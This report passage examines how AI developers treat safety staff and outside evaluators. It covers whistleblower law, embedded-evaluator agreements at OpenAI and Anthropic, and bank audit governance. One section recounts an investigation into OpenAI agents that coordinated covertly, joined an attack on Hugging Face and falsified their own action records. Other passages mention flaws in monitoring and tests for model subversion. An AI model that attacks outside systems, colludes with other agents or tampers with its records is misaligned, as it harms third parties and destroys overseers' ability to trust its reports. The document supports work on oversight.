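Earlier cases at OpenAI raise suspicion about this one but don't prove anything about it. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, the company reportedly fired another safety researcher, Pavel Izmailov, alongside Aschenbrenner. In January 2026 it dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue that retaliation in such a case is nearly impossible to prove, and that this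 itself sends a message to everyone still at the company.

Colleagues can react to that message even if the dismissals were justified. Korbak says former co-workers have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Since they do not know which act got the three fired, their safest course is to avoid anything similar, including contacts that OpenAI says it wants.

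### California's law for safety staff

Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has protected whistleblowers who are "covered employees", meaning employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The definition fits internal evaluators well, but it leaves out an engineer without safety duties who notices a danger.

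The law protects an employee who reports that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the act. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe this, so an employee who turns out to be wrong can still be protected. The developer may not retaliate or use a contract or policy to prevent the disclosure.

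A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues consider this threshold too narrow given how uncertain the risks are. An evaluator with one worrying test result may be unable to tell whether 5 people or 500 are at risk. Disclosures of violations partly make up for this. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so an evaluator can report a skipped test as a violation if the framework promised it, without predicting a death toll.

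Protection also depends on who receives the report. The law covers disclosures to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list journalists or outside evaluators. Balesni may have made a protected disclosure when he took his concerns about opaque designs to a senior executive, if he reasonably believed the designs created a catastrophic danger. The law is much less likely to cover Korbak's conversations with METR, even though OpenAI had assigned him to the collaboration. As developers bring in more outside evaluators, more of their safety staff will have jobs that involve talking to people the law does not list.

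SB 53 also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates. At least once a quarter, it must also share reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report. This gives evaluators a route to the board that OpenAI's published procedures do not otherwise guarantee. However, a quarterly update could reach the board too late if a launch is a week away. Anonymity may also offer little protection, since a report about a test that four people ran has only four likely authors.

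An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the court may award legal fees. The employee must first show that the protected disclosure probably contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. The employee can also ask for a temporary injunction, and the court must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees.

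Under these rules, if one of the three sued OpenAI and passed the first stage, the company would have to support its claim of a breach of trust with evidence, and citing "clear policies" would no longer be enough. But the first stage may be difficult for an employee who has no written reasons for the dismissal and no access to the company's messages. A lawsuit could force OpenAI to hand over some of that material, but the employee would have to be willing to sue a former employer with far more money.

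### Europe and the federal bill

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers a wider group, including contractors and former employees. It protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, and the EU's AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of that act. Once whistleblowers show that they made a report and then suffered harm at work, the law presumes retaliation, and the employer has to justify its action. In California, an employee has to prove a link between the report and the harm before the burden shifts to the employer.

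The directive also allows whistleblowers to go public in some cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. But it applies only to breaches of law, so a report about a dangerous model that breaks no rule could fall outside it. It is also of limited use to evaluators in San Francisco, whose employment disputes would normally come under American law.

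The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI workers. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind pointed out in June 2024 that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to fill this gap. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of casualties. The phrase comes from the whistleblower law for federal employees, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe.

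Under the bill, workers could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. If the company retaliated, they could win back their jobs and double the back pay owed, according to LegiSletter's *S. 1792* (2026). The bill would also bar companies from using employment contracts to force such disputes into private arbitration, where evidence usually stays private, limiting outside oversight.

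The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has wide support but has made little progress. 22 groups support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons filed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress normally passes. Grassley also tried to pass the bill itself in the Senate by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). By mid-November the defence bill was also in doubt, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

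Bills that have not passed lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to start again under new leadership. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A different federal package, according to the office of one of its authors, could replace SB 53, California's frontier safety law, with national rules (cited in Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The draft also contains whistleblower protections, so its effect on evaluators would depend on whether they are as strong as SB 53's.

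### Remedy afterwards or approval beforehand

All these laws deal mainly with retaliation after it has happened. Suppose an evaluator reports a dangerous result on Monday and the launch is on Friday. The company fires her on Tuesday for an alleged leak and releases the model as planned. Two years later, a court finds that the leak was a pretext and awards her back pay. The award may discourage other managers from doing the same, but it comes too late for anyone to act on her test result.

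Under a rule of prior approval, the company could not dismiss an evaluator until an independent body agreed. The company would have to make its case first, and the evaluator would remain an employee in the meantime. If the company wanted to remove the author of an adverse finding three days before a launch, its request would also alert somebody outside management, who could ask to see the finding.

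Rules that protect particular employees from dismissal already exist in other settings. In Germany, works councils represent employees, and an employer needs the council's consent to dismiss one of its members without notice. If the council refuses, the employer can ask a labour court to consent instead. Some heads of internal audit and data protection officers also have special protection against removal. SB 53 has no comparable requirement, and neither the directive nor Grassley's bill, as its supporters describe it, would add one.

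Even where dismissals need prior approval, a company can sideline evaluators by moving them to other work, cutting their computing budget or dissolving their team. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which had worked on long-term dangers from advanced AI, after its two leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, had complained that the team was struggling to get computing power. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that OpenAI said it was redistributing the team's work. A rule that covered only dismissals would not have applied to the team's disbanding.

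### Acting quickly on leaks

Employers have a serious argument for dismissing a suspected leaker without waiting for anyone's approval. The design of a leading model may be worth billions of dollars, and a company cannot take back a leaked secret. While it waits, the employee may still be able to copy files or delete messages. Foreign governments and competitors want the same information, and weeks before the dismissals police had arrested a man for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms. Leaks can also be a safety problem, and Grassley's whistleblower bill covers reports of weaknesses that could let foreign entities acquire AI technology.

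Other developers also worry about leaks. When Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access", it told its employees not to share model architectures with them because the risk of leaks was high. OpenAI also has a fair point about trust, since a researcher who has repeatedly broken clear rules on secrets cannot keep access to those secrets just because he or she works on safety. If safety evaluators could never be dismissed, their colleagues would complain, and careless evaluators would have too much protection.

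But the need for speed applies to access, and a company can cut off access within minutes without dismissing anyone. It can collect the employee's badge and laptop, close the accounts, order the employee to preserve messages, and decide later whether to dismiss them. At OpenAI, the dismissals came about a week after the phone checks and about a month after The Information's article. An outside reviewer could have examined at least some of the evidence in that time.

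A procedure that served both interests could begin by suspending the evaluator on full pay, including any shares due to vest, which can be worth more than a salary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in equity when he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

Within a few days, the company would give the employee a written allegation that identified the information, the rule and the date. If that description was too sensitive to leave the building, the employee could read it on the premises. A reviewer from outside management would then hear both sides and see the logs. The reviewer would also check how the company had treated similar breaches and whether the employee had recently reported an adverse finding. A deadline of two or three weeks would limit the burden on the company.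 The same review could apply to forced transfers and to the closure of an evaluation team, which would close the gap that the Superalignment case illustrates.

Afterwards the reviewer could publish one or two sentences on whether the evidence supported the allegation and whether safety concerns played a part in the dismissal, without disclosing any design. Remaining staff and the public would then have a judgement from someone other than the accuser or the accused, which nobody has provided in the OpenAI case.

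Choosing the reviewer is the hard part. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already has authority over safety matters and received the researchers' letter, but its members are directors of the foundation that controls the company. A retired judge with a security clearance would be more independent, although the company might still choose and pay the judge. A public body would be the most independent, but it would need staff who could understand the technical evidence and whom the company trusted with its secrets.

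Clear rules on outside contacts would make any reviewer's job easier. If OpenAI had listed whom Korbak could speak to, about what, and through which channels, a reviewer could have checked his messages against the list. Without such a list, OpenAI can call a contact a breach of trust, the employee can call it part of the job, and both may be sincere.

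## What may outside evaluators see, ask and publish?

A developer cannot dismiss outside evaluators, but it can control what they examine, whom they question and what they publish, and it can decline to invite them back. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to take in embedded evaluators, who belong to outside organisations but work inside a developer under an access agreement. Unlike nuclear inspectors, embedded evaluators have no legal right of entry and get only the access their agreements give them. Those agreements vary widely, even at the same company.

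### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let outside researchers Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research study what had happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes what they found and the conditions they worked under.

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit, starting on the evening of July 29. It invited the researchers back on August 5 and 6 to clarify how it had compiled the data, and again on August 15 and 16, after they had pointed out that the data were incomplete. By the end, the researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on an improvised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and unedited reasoning. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated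 from one another, but about 1,200 of them used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

The extra visits improved the findings. Until the third one, the researchers thought that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, meant a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. It was actually a name, usually for an agent that organised much of the work. The researchers might well have published this mistake if OpenAI had limited them to two days.

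OpenAI also set the dates under investigation. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal inquiry or its planned repairs. The researchers could therefore describe what the agents did, but could not judge whether OpenAI's managers had handled the risk well. OpenAI wrote a separate report, which the researchers did not see before publication and did not check.

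The datasets missed a small fraction of the agents' activity, and some agents had tampered with their own records. About 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated contained at least one falsified action. The three people on the team could not read that much text in the time they had, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt later wrote that these agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

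OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. The researchers' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the researchers paraphrased others. The researchers could tell readers whether the redactions had removed anything important to their conclusions, and they wrote that nothing important was missing except where noted.

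METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The evaluators knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they acknowledge in a footnote that this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but the footnote shows that a developer can influence a report without requesting any changes, because the evaluators hope that it and its competitors will let them investigate future incidents.

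METR and Redwood accepted stricter terms, including on publication, for another project at OpenAI that summer. From July 21 to August 11, one researcher from each organisation tested the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received only a broad summary. OpenAI could also redact the summary, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose the redactions.

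### Why evaluators want to work inside

Outside evaluators used to receive a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do serious harm while only the developer's staff are using it. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model, and nobody can learn about these by questioning the model alone. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

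Earlier in 2026, some developers had shared more than the final model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved which non-public information METR could disclose in the public report.

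In July METR listed what it would need to investigate an incident thoroughly. According to The Decoder, the list included running every model involved, seeing complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. METR also wanted experiments to test whether removing part of the training data changes the behaviour. OpenAI granted some of this during the Hugging Face investigation, but six days is very little time for work on that scale.

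On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access", meaning access comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions. In the difficult talks that followed, both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic later became more open, according to Reuters reporting carried in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

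### The agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. CNA reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic generally tries to share architecture, after internal approval, when an assessment requires it. Anthropic also encourages its staff to speak to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks.

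Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions, but only within narrow categories that the two organisations fixed in advance. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted text.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier, although Anthropic may expand its rights after its current review. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, also has narrower rights than METR.

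Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four assessors, studies whether AI models deceive or undermine their developers. It will send six people to OpenAI for four months to test four claims about subversion, meaning a model's covert work against its developer's intentions. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Apollo can use material including code, datasets, training results and partly trained versions of models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarises a TechCrunch report.

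Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation. It published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, so outsiders can compare them with Apollo's and with METR's at Anthropic. In the table, "not stated" means neither the evaluators' announcements nor the press accounts used here give the term. The entries on Slack, the messaging service that OpenAI's staff use, come from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale.

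| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the staff | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about subversion | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Duration | Not stated | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Models and records | Roughly what internal risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged information and architecture | Agreed models and periods; related code, data and training results | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
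| Conversations with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI selects the employees; Apollo can suggest others | Researchers whom OpenAI approves in advance |
| Internal messages | Not stated | No Slack | No Slack |
| Pay | None | Not stated | None; OpenAI supplies computing, devices and workspace |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
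| Publication | No company veto | Two reports, with limits on what employees say | Transluce controls the text, but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Appeal | METR can dispute redactions in public | Not stated | OpenAI executives, then a committee of directors |

Less is public about the other four arrangements. METR's main project at OpenAI concerns the company's largest reinforcement learning run, training in which a model learns by trial and reward. Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs.

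| Arrangement | Scope | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 risk report | Lowest tier | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended | More limited than METR's | More limited than METR's |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one training run, with a second project on monitoring planned | Samples of model versions, training and test records, and monitoring records | Not stated |
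| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | "Deep access", not defined | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

METR's position differs between the two companies. At OpenAI it can set its own priorities, but only within a training run that OpenAI has selected. Mother Jones noted that OpenAI acknowledged, in a footnote to its announcement, that METR had proposed a broader scope. If METR's staff found signs that a problem had begun in an earlier run, they would need OpenAI's agreement to investigate that run.

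### Results on unreleased models

Transluce's agreement with OpenAI prevents it from publishing results about internal-only models, which OpenAI uses itself but has not released. OpenAI will give Transluce access to at least one such model. If Transluce finds that this model deceives people in ways OpenAI's tests miss, it can tell the company and the Safety and Security Committee but not the public. The committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

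The rule covers some of the models that most need outside scrutiny. One of the models in the experiments that led to the Hugging Face attack was internal. Wijk and colleagues could discuss it in their report, but under Transluce's terms they would have had to leave it out. OpenAI also controls how long the rule applies to a model, because it decides when to release the model. The rule would bar Transluce from publishing anything about the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for as long as OpenAI held it back. Transluce's summary of the terms leaves open whether the team could publish its earlier results if OpenAI released the model later.

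OpenAI may have good reasons for the rule. Competitors could learn from test results what it is about to launch, and a fault in a model still in training may be gone a month later. But both reasons weaken with time, so a delay of a few months would deal with them. The public also has an interest in models that never go on sale, because a model can attack somebody else's computers from inside a developer's network.

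Transluce has a reliable route to the directors for findings it cannot publish. It must first raise disagreements about access or redactions with its contact at OpenAI, and can then take them to executives and the committee. If that does not settle the matter, it can go to the committee directly. OpenAI's published procedures give its own safety staff no such route, so Transluce's evaluators, who are on a six-week pilot, are better protected in this respect than permanent employees.

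### What employees tell evaluators

Staff can direct an evaluator to records that a search would miss. OpenAI selects the employees who may speak to Apollo. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to an NPR report in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer with a complaint about a manager might therefore say nothing, particularly after the October dismissals.

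Apollo also can't publish what it learns from these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests that the information is correct or Apollo has independent evidence for the finding, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes.

Suppose an engineer on the approved list tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm this, and can publish it if OpenAI does. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can still publish it if it finds the gap in the system's logs and those logs fall within the agreed models and dates. Otherwise, Apollo can report only that OpenAI refused an attestation and how the refusal limits its conclusions.

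Asking the company to confirm what one employee says can be sensible, because the engineer may have misunderstood a planned shutdown or may not know that a second monitor was running. Journalists and auditors also look for a second source, but they do not usually let the organisation under examination decide whether a statement counts as confirmed. A company can withhold its attestation because it honestly disputes the facts, but also because it fears embarrassment.

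Anthropic's reported terms for METR include no list of approved employees, and the company encourages employees to share information, which reduces the risk for those who do. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had asked for more than encouragement, proposing that developers allow private interviews with staff.

### Telling readers what is missing

Apollo and Transluce can both tell readers how the restrictions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also list the access it requested and what OpenAI approved and declined. Readers can then give less weight to a favourable conclusion if the evaluators never saw the records most likely to contradict it. In the monitoring pilot that summer, readers could not be sure they would be told about the redactions.

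Evaluators can disclose only the gaps they know about. Transluce can report that OpenAI refused to provide a log, but it cannot ask for a log that nobody has mentioned. Evaluators are most likely to learn that such a log exists through access to Slack or unrestricted conversations with staff, and OpenAI's assessors have neither.

A developer can give outside evaluators extensive access and still limit what they publish. On November 5, METR published an analysis of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, based on about 11 weeks of internal data and on interviews with staff. METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

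Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and now its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. This project was separate from the embedded programme, but the same disagreement could arise there. METR's own independence matters more when readers must trust its judgement of evidence they cannot see.

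### Did OpenAI provide employee-like access?

OpenAI's agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce writes in its announcement that its access is not comparable to employee-level or employee-like access. Apollo calls its pilot a first step towards broader rights. Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to speak to employees, and that none could read Slack.

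OpenAI describes the programme more favourably. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes it as saying that assessors receive some of the resources its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. These include model versions, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the staff responsible. Outsiders received far less when they tested only finished models. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and the value of the investigations, but points out that OpenAI linked the programme to a voluntary accord with the White House and did not mention Altman's promise.

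The company replied to its critics that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. It told NPR it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and could seek official statements about things they had learned informally.

OpenAI is right that the field has no settled rules, but it had detailed proposals to draw on. In September more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter to AI developers. It calls for evaluators to have as much access as a company's own highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff. Under its conditions, evaluators would keep editorial control and could communicate unfiltered with the board. Any redactions would go through a time-limited process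 and protect only specified interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.

The letter also cites AEF-1, a standard from the same forum that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. METR, Transluce and SecureBio had already begun to use it. AEF-1 does not settle every question about embedded work, and the letter's signatories concede that much more is needed. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot, so readers can compare them with those of other evaluations that use the standard and spot weak terms, though the standard cannot force a company to improve them.

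Several signatories work for organisations that have since accepted less than the letter demands. Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, signed it in a personal capacity in September, and by November Transluce had agreed to the six-week pilot. An evaluator that turns down poor terms learns nothing about the models, and the developer can approach another organisation. Evaluators would have more bargaining power if they refused the same terms together. Anthropic's agreement with METR also helps them by showing that a leading developer can give up its veto and open its internal systems.

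### Security, secrets and time for repairs

Developers have good reasons to limit access, and security is the easiest to defend. An outside organisation that holds secrets from several developers is an attractive target for thieves. METR (2026) describes two security incidents of its own. In March one of its researchers, who had no access to sensitive material, ran AI agents on a personal server with a faulty application that silently switched off its login check. An attacker found the server and stole a key to METR's account for public models. In the second incident, attackers systematically probed METR's public infrastructure. They could in principle have reached some sensitive model outputs, but METR believes they did not.

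Those incidents support rules about where evaluators work and which computers they use. They are a much weaker justification for a list of approved employees, because a private conversation in OpenAI's offices doesn't put files on an outside server.

Trade secrets raise a harder problem, because evaluators often work for competing developers and may later join one of them. Anthropic separates its embedded METR team from the METR researchers who work with the company on other projects. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols that include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Such measures let evaluators read sensitive material while limiting its spread. But some trade secrets are also evidence about safety. For example, if a change in a model's design made its reasoning harder to monitor, a report that omitted the change would not explain the cause of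 the danger.

Developers also want time to fix a fault before an evaluator publishes it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI included this among the seven principles for assessors it issued in September. This is reasonable, because anyone who read about an unfixed vulnerability in OpenAI's monitoring could try to exploit it, including an AI agent with internet access. After the monitoring pilot, OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but neither evaluator had verified the fixes. A fixed publication deadline and a right for evaluators to test the fixes would protect the company's users without letting it delay bad news indefinitely.

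### Money and other business

METR relies on donations and accepts no payment from developers for its evaluations. In August 2026, it reported on its list of updates that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The $400,000 of free model use in the Hugging Face investigation was less than 1% of that sum. METR could easily survive without such credits, which it also uses for research and engineering. But only developers can give it access to their unreleased models, so it depends on them mainly for access.

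Transluce likewise takes no payment from OpenAI, which supplies computing and workspace. Working unpaid removes one source of bias, which researchers have measured in experiments on who pays auditors. But only organisations with generous donors can afford to do it. As developers need more evaluators, some will have to find other funding. The open letter calls for funding that would continue even after a report embarrassed the company.

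In December 2025, Accenture announced a multi-year partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude models to corporate customers. Its subsidiary Faculty now has a role in evaluating those models. Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may pass this test because it has many other clients. The open letter's stricter test is that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developer. A partner that sells Claude would struggle to meet that test, and a damaging report could hurt its own sales.

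Goodfire's arrangement raises questions about its purpose as well as its independence. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and been turned down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values being a separate company. But the main audience for its work is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. Under the Three Lines Model, Goodfire would be helping the first line build a safer model. OpenAI may benefit greatly from that help, but the public should not count it as an independent check on the company.

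Disclosure and conditions on pay can reduce these conflicts, but the developer still chooses the evaluator. Anthropic compares its programme with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. It concedes that the comparison is imperfect, and one difference is that banks do not choose their examiners.

### How much assurance can these arrangements give?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe how far outsiders can rely on an audit of an AI developer. The lowest, AAL-1, covers audits of particular systems over a limited time. The highest, AAL-4, requires continuous verification that would hold up even if the developer tried to deceive the auditors. Such a scale could stop a company from calling both a six-week visit and a permanent inspection "independent."

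Nobody has published an official rating of the new arrangements, and too little is known about their terms to rate them exactly. Transluce's pilot is near the bottom of the scale because it is short, covers only selected tests and needs OpenAI's approval for further access. Apollo has more time and can examine training records, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest of the three because it has broad access to internal systems and Anthropic cannot veto its findings.

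Even METR's arrangement falls short of AAL-4. Its staff work on Anthropic's systems with Anthropic's permission, and the reported terms give them no way to prove that the records they see are complete. To detect dishonesty, METR would need a way to check those records against evidence that Anthropic did not control.

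## How do internal audit and compliance units stay independent?

An overseer on the company's staff can find evidence more easily than an embedded evaluator. She is in the building all year, knows which systems exist and hears about problems before anyone writes them down. But the company pays her salary, and her managers may not like what she finds. Many industries employ such overseers. Some protect them by giving directors control over their dismissal, others by barring managers from instructing them or by making sales illegal without their approval.

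### The head of internal audit

Most of the protection for internal auditors applies only to the head of audit. The current professional rules, the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), took effect on January 9, 2025, according to Grant Thornton's *New Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024). Under these rules, the board authorises the appointment and removal of the head of audit. Senior managers can give their views on both, but a chief executive who wants to remove the head of audit must first persuade the board.

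Directors have less say over the head of audit's pay, because they only give managers input on her performance review and salary. The previous standards, from 2017, gave board approval of the salary as an example of a proper reporting relationship. Under the current standards, a chief executive who cannot dismiss the head of audit may still be able to cut her bonus. The board does approve the unit's budget, so managers should not be able to leave it short of staff without the directors noticing.

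The head of audit should preferably report administratively to the chief executive, because reporting to a lower-ranking manager can create a conflict of interest. For example, if she reports to the finance director, who also runs the treasury, she is checking her own boss's work when she audits the treasury. She should meet privately with the board at least once a year, and the Institute considers quarterly meetings better practice.

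Auditors need unrestricted access to the records, staff and property relevant to their work. Managers may not always grant it, so the standards require the head of audit to confirm to the board at least once a year that the unit is independent, and to report any incident that may have impaired its independence. Such incidents include managers withholding records, pressing auditors to change a finding or cutting the budget until the unit can't do its job. If a manager at an AI developer withheld the logs of a failed test for two months, the head of audit would have to tell the board, even if the auditors never got the logs.

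The public would probably not hear about it, because the duty is to inform the board. The standards are professional rules that a private company can ignore unless a law or contract requires them. A company that adopts them can still drop a protection if the head of audit agrees and documents the reasons and an alternative. If she disagrees, she can record that the unit does not meet the standards and make the record available to an outside quality assessor, but she cannot force the company to comply. In an organisation with no separate governing body, the "board" may be the chief executive and senior managers, so she would report to the people she audits.

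### Risk and audit executives at large banks

American bank regulators protect the second line as well as the third, so their approach is especially relevant to AI evaluation teams. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, adopted heightened standards in 2014 in response to the financial crisis. The standards cover the chief audit executive and the chief risk executive, whose unit measures and monitors the risks the rest of the bank takes.

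Under the OCC (2023) guidelines, the board or its risk committee approves the appointment, removal and annual pay of the chief risk executive. The audit committee does the same for the chief audit executive. Both executives rank one level below the chief executive. The chief risk executive has unrestricted access to the board and its committees, and the chief audit executive has unrestricted access to the audit committee. No executive from a front-line unit, such as one that earns revenue, may oversee either executive's unit.

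The risk unit must also tell the board or its risk committee when its assessment of a material risk differs from the chief executive's, and when the chief executive significantly departs from the bank's risk rules. Directors learn about a serious disagreement without having to ask. OpenAI's published procedures do not require this. Under OpenAI's July 2026 reorganisation, the interim head of safety systems reported to a vice-president who also ran research. That arrangement would break the rule on front-line executives if model research counted as a front-line activity.

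On December 23, 2025, the OCC proposed raising the threshold for these rules from $50 billion in assets to $700 billion (OCC, 2025). That would cut the number of organisations covered from 31 to five, according to Mondaq's *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold For Applying Heightened Standards*. The OCC argued that the benefits might justify the burden only at the largest and most complex banks, and it asked whether to remove or adjust some of internal audit's duties. Banks no longer covered would still have to manage their risks well. Federal Reserve standards might continue to apply to some with at least $100 billion in assets, according to Mondaq's *OCC Proposes To Raise Threshold For Applying Guidelines Establishing Heightened Standards*.

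A second change limits when examiners can require a bank to fix a weak risk or audit unit. On August 27, 2026, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation finalised a rule restricting the use of "matters requiring attention", which are formal findings that a bank has to correct. National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Rules to Refocus Bank Supervision* reports that an examiner now needs either an actual violation of banking law or an imprudent practice that could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm. Lesser weaknesses become "supervisory observations", which the bank need not fix or take to its board. According to Mondaq's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency And Consistency*, the definition of harm covers nearly all the components of examiners' bank ratings but leaves out the one for management.

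Under this rule, an examiner who finds that a chief executive has sidelined the head of audit may have to show that losses are likely to result before the bank must act. The rule may be a sensible way to stop examiners from demanding paperwork for its own sake. But it would be a poor test for AI developers, since much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company and might never threaten its finances.

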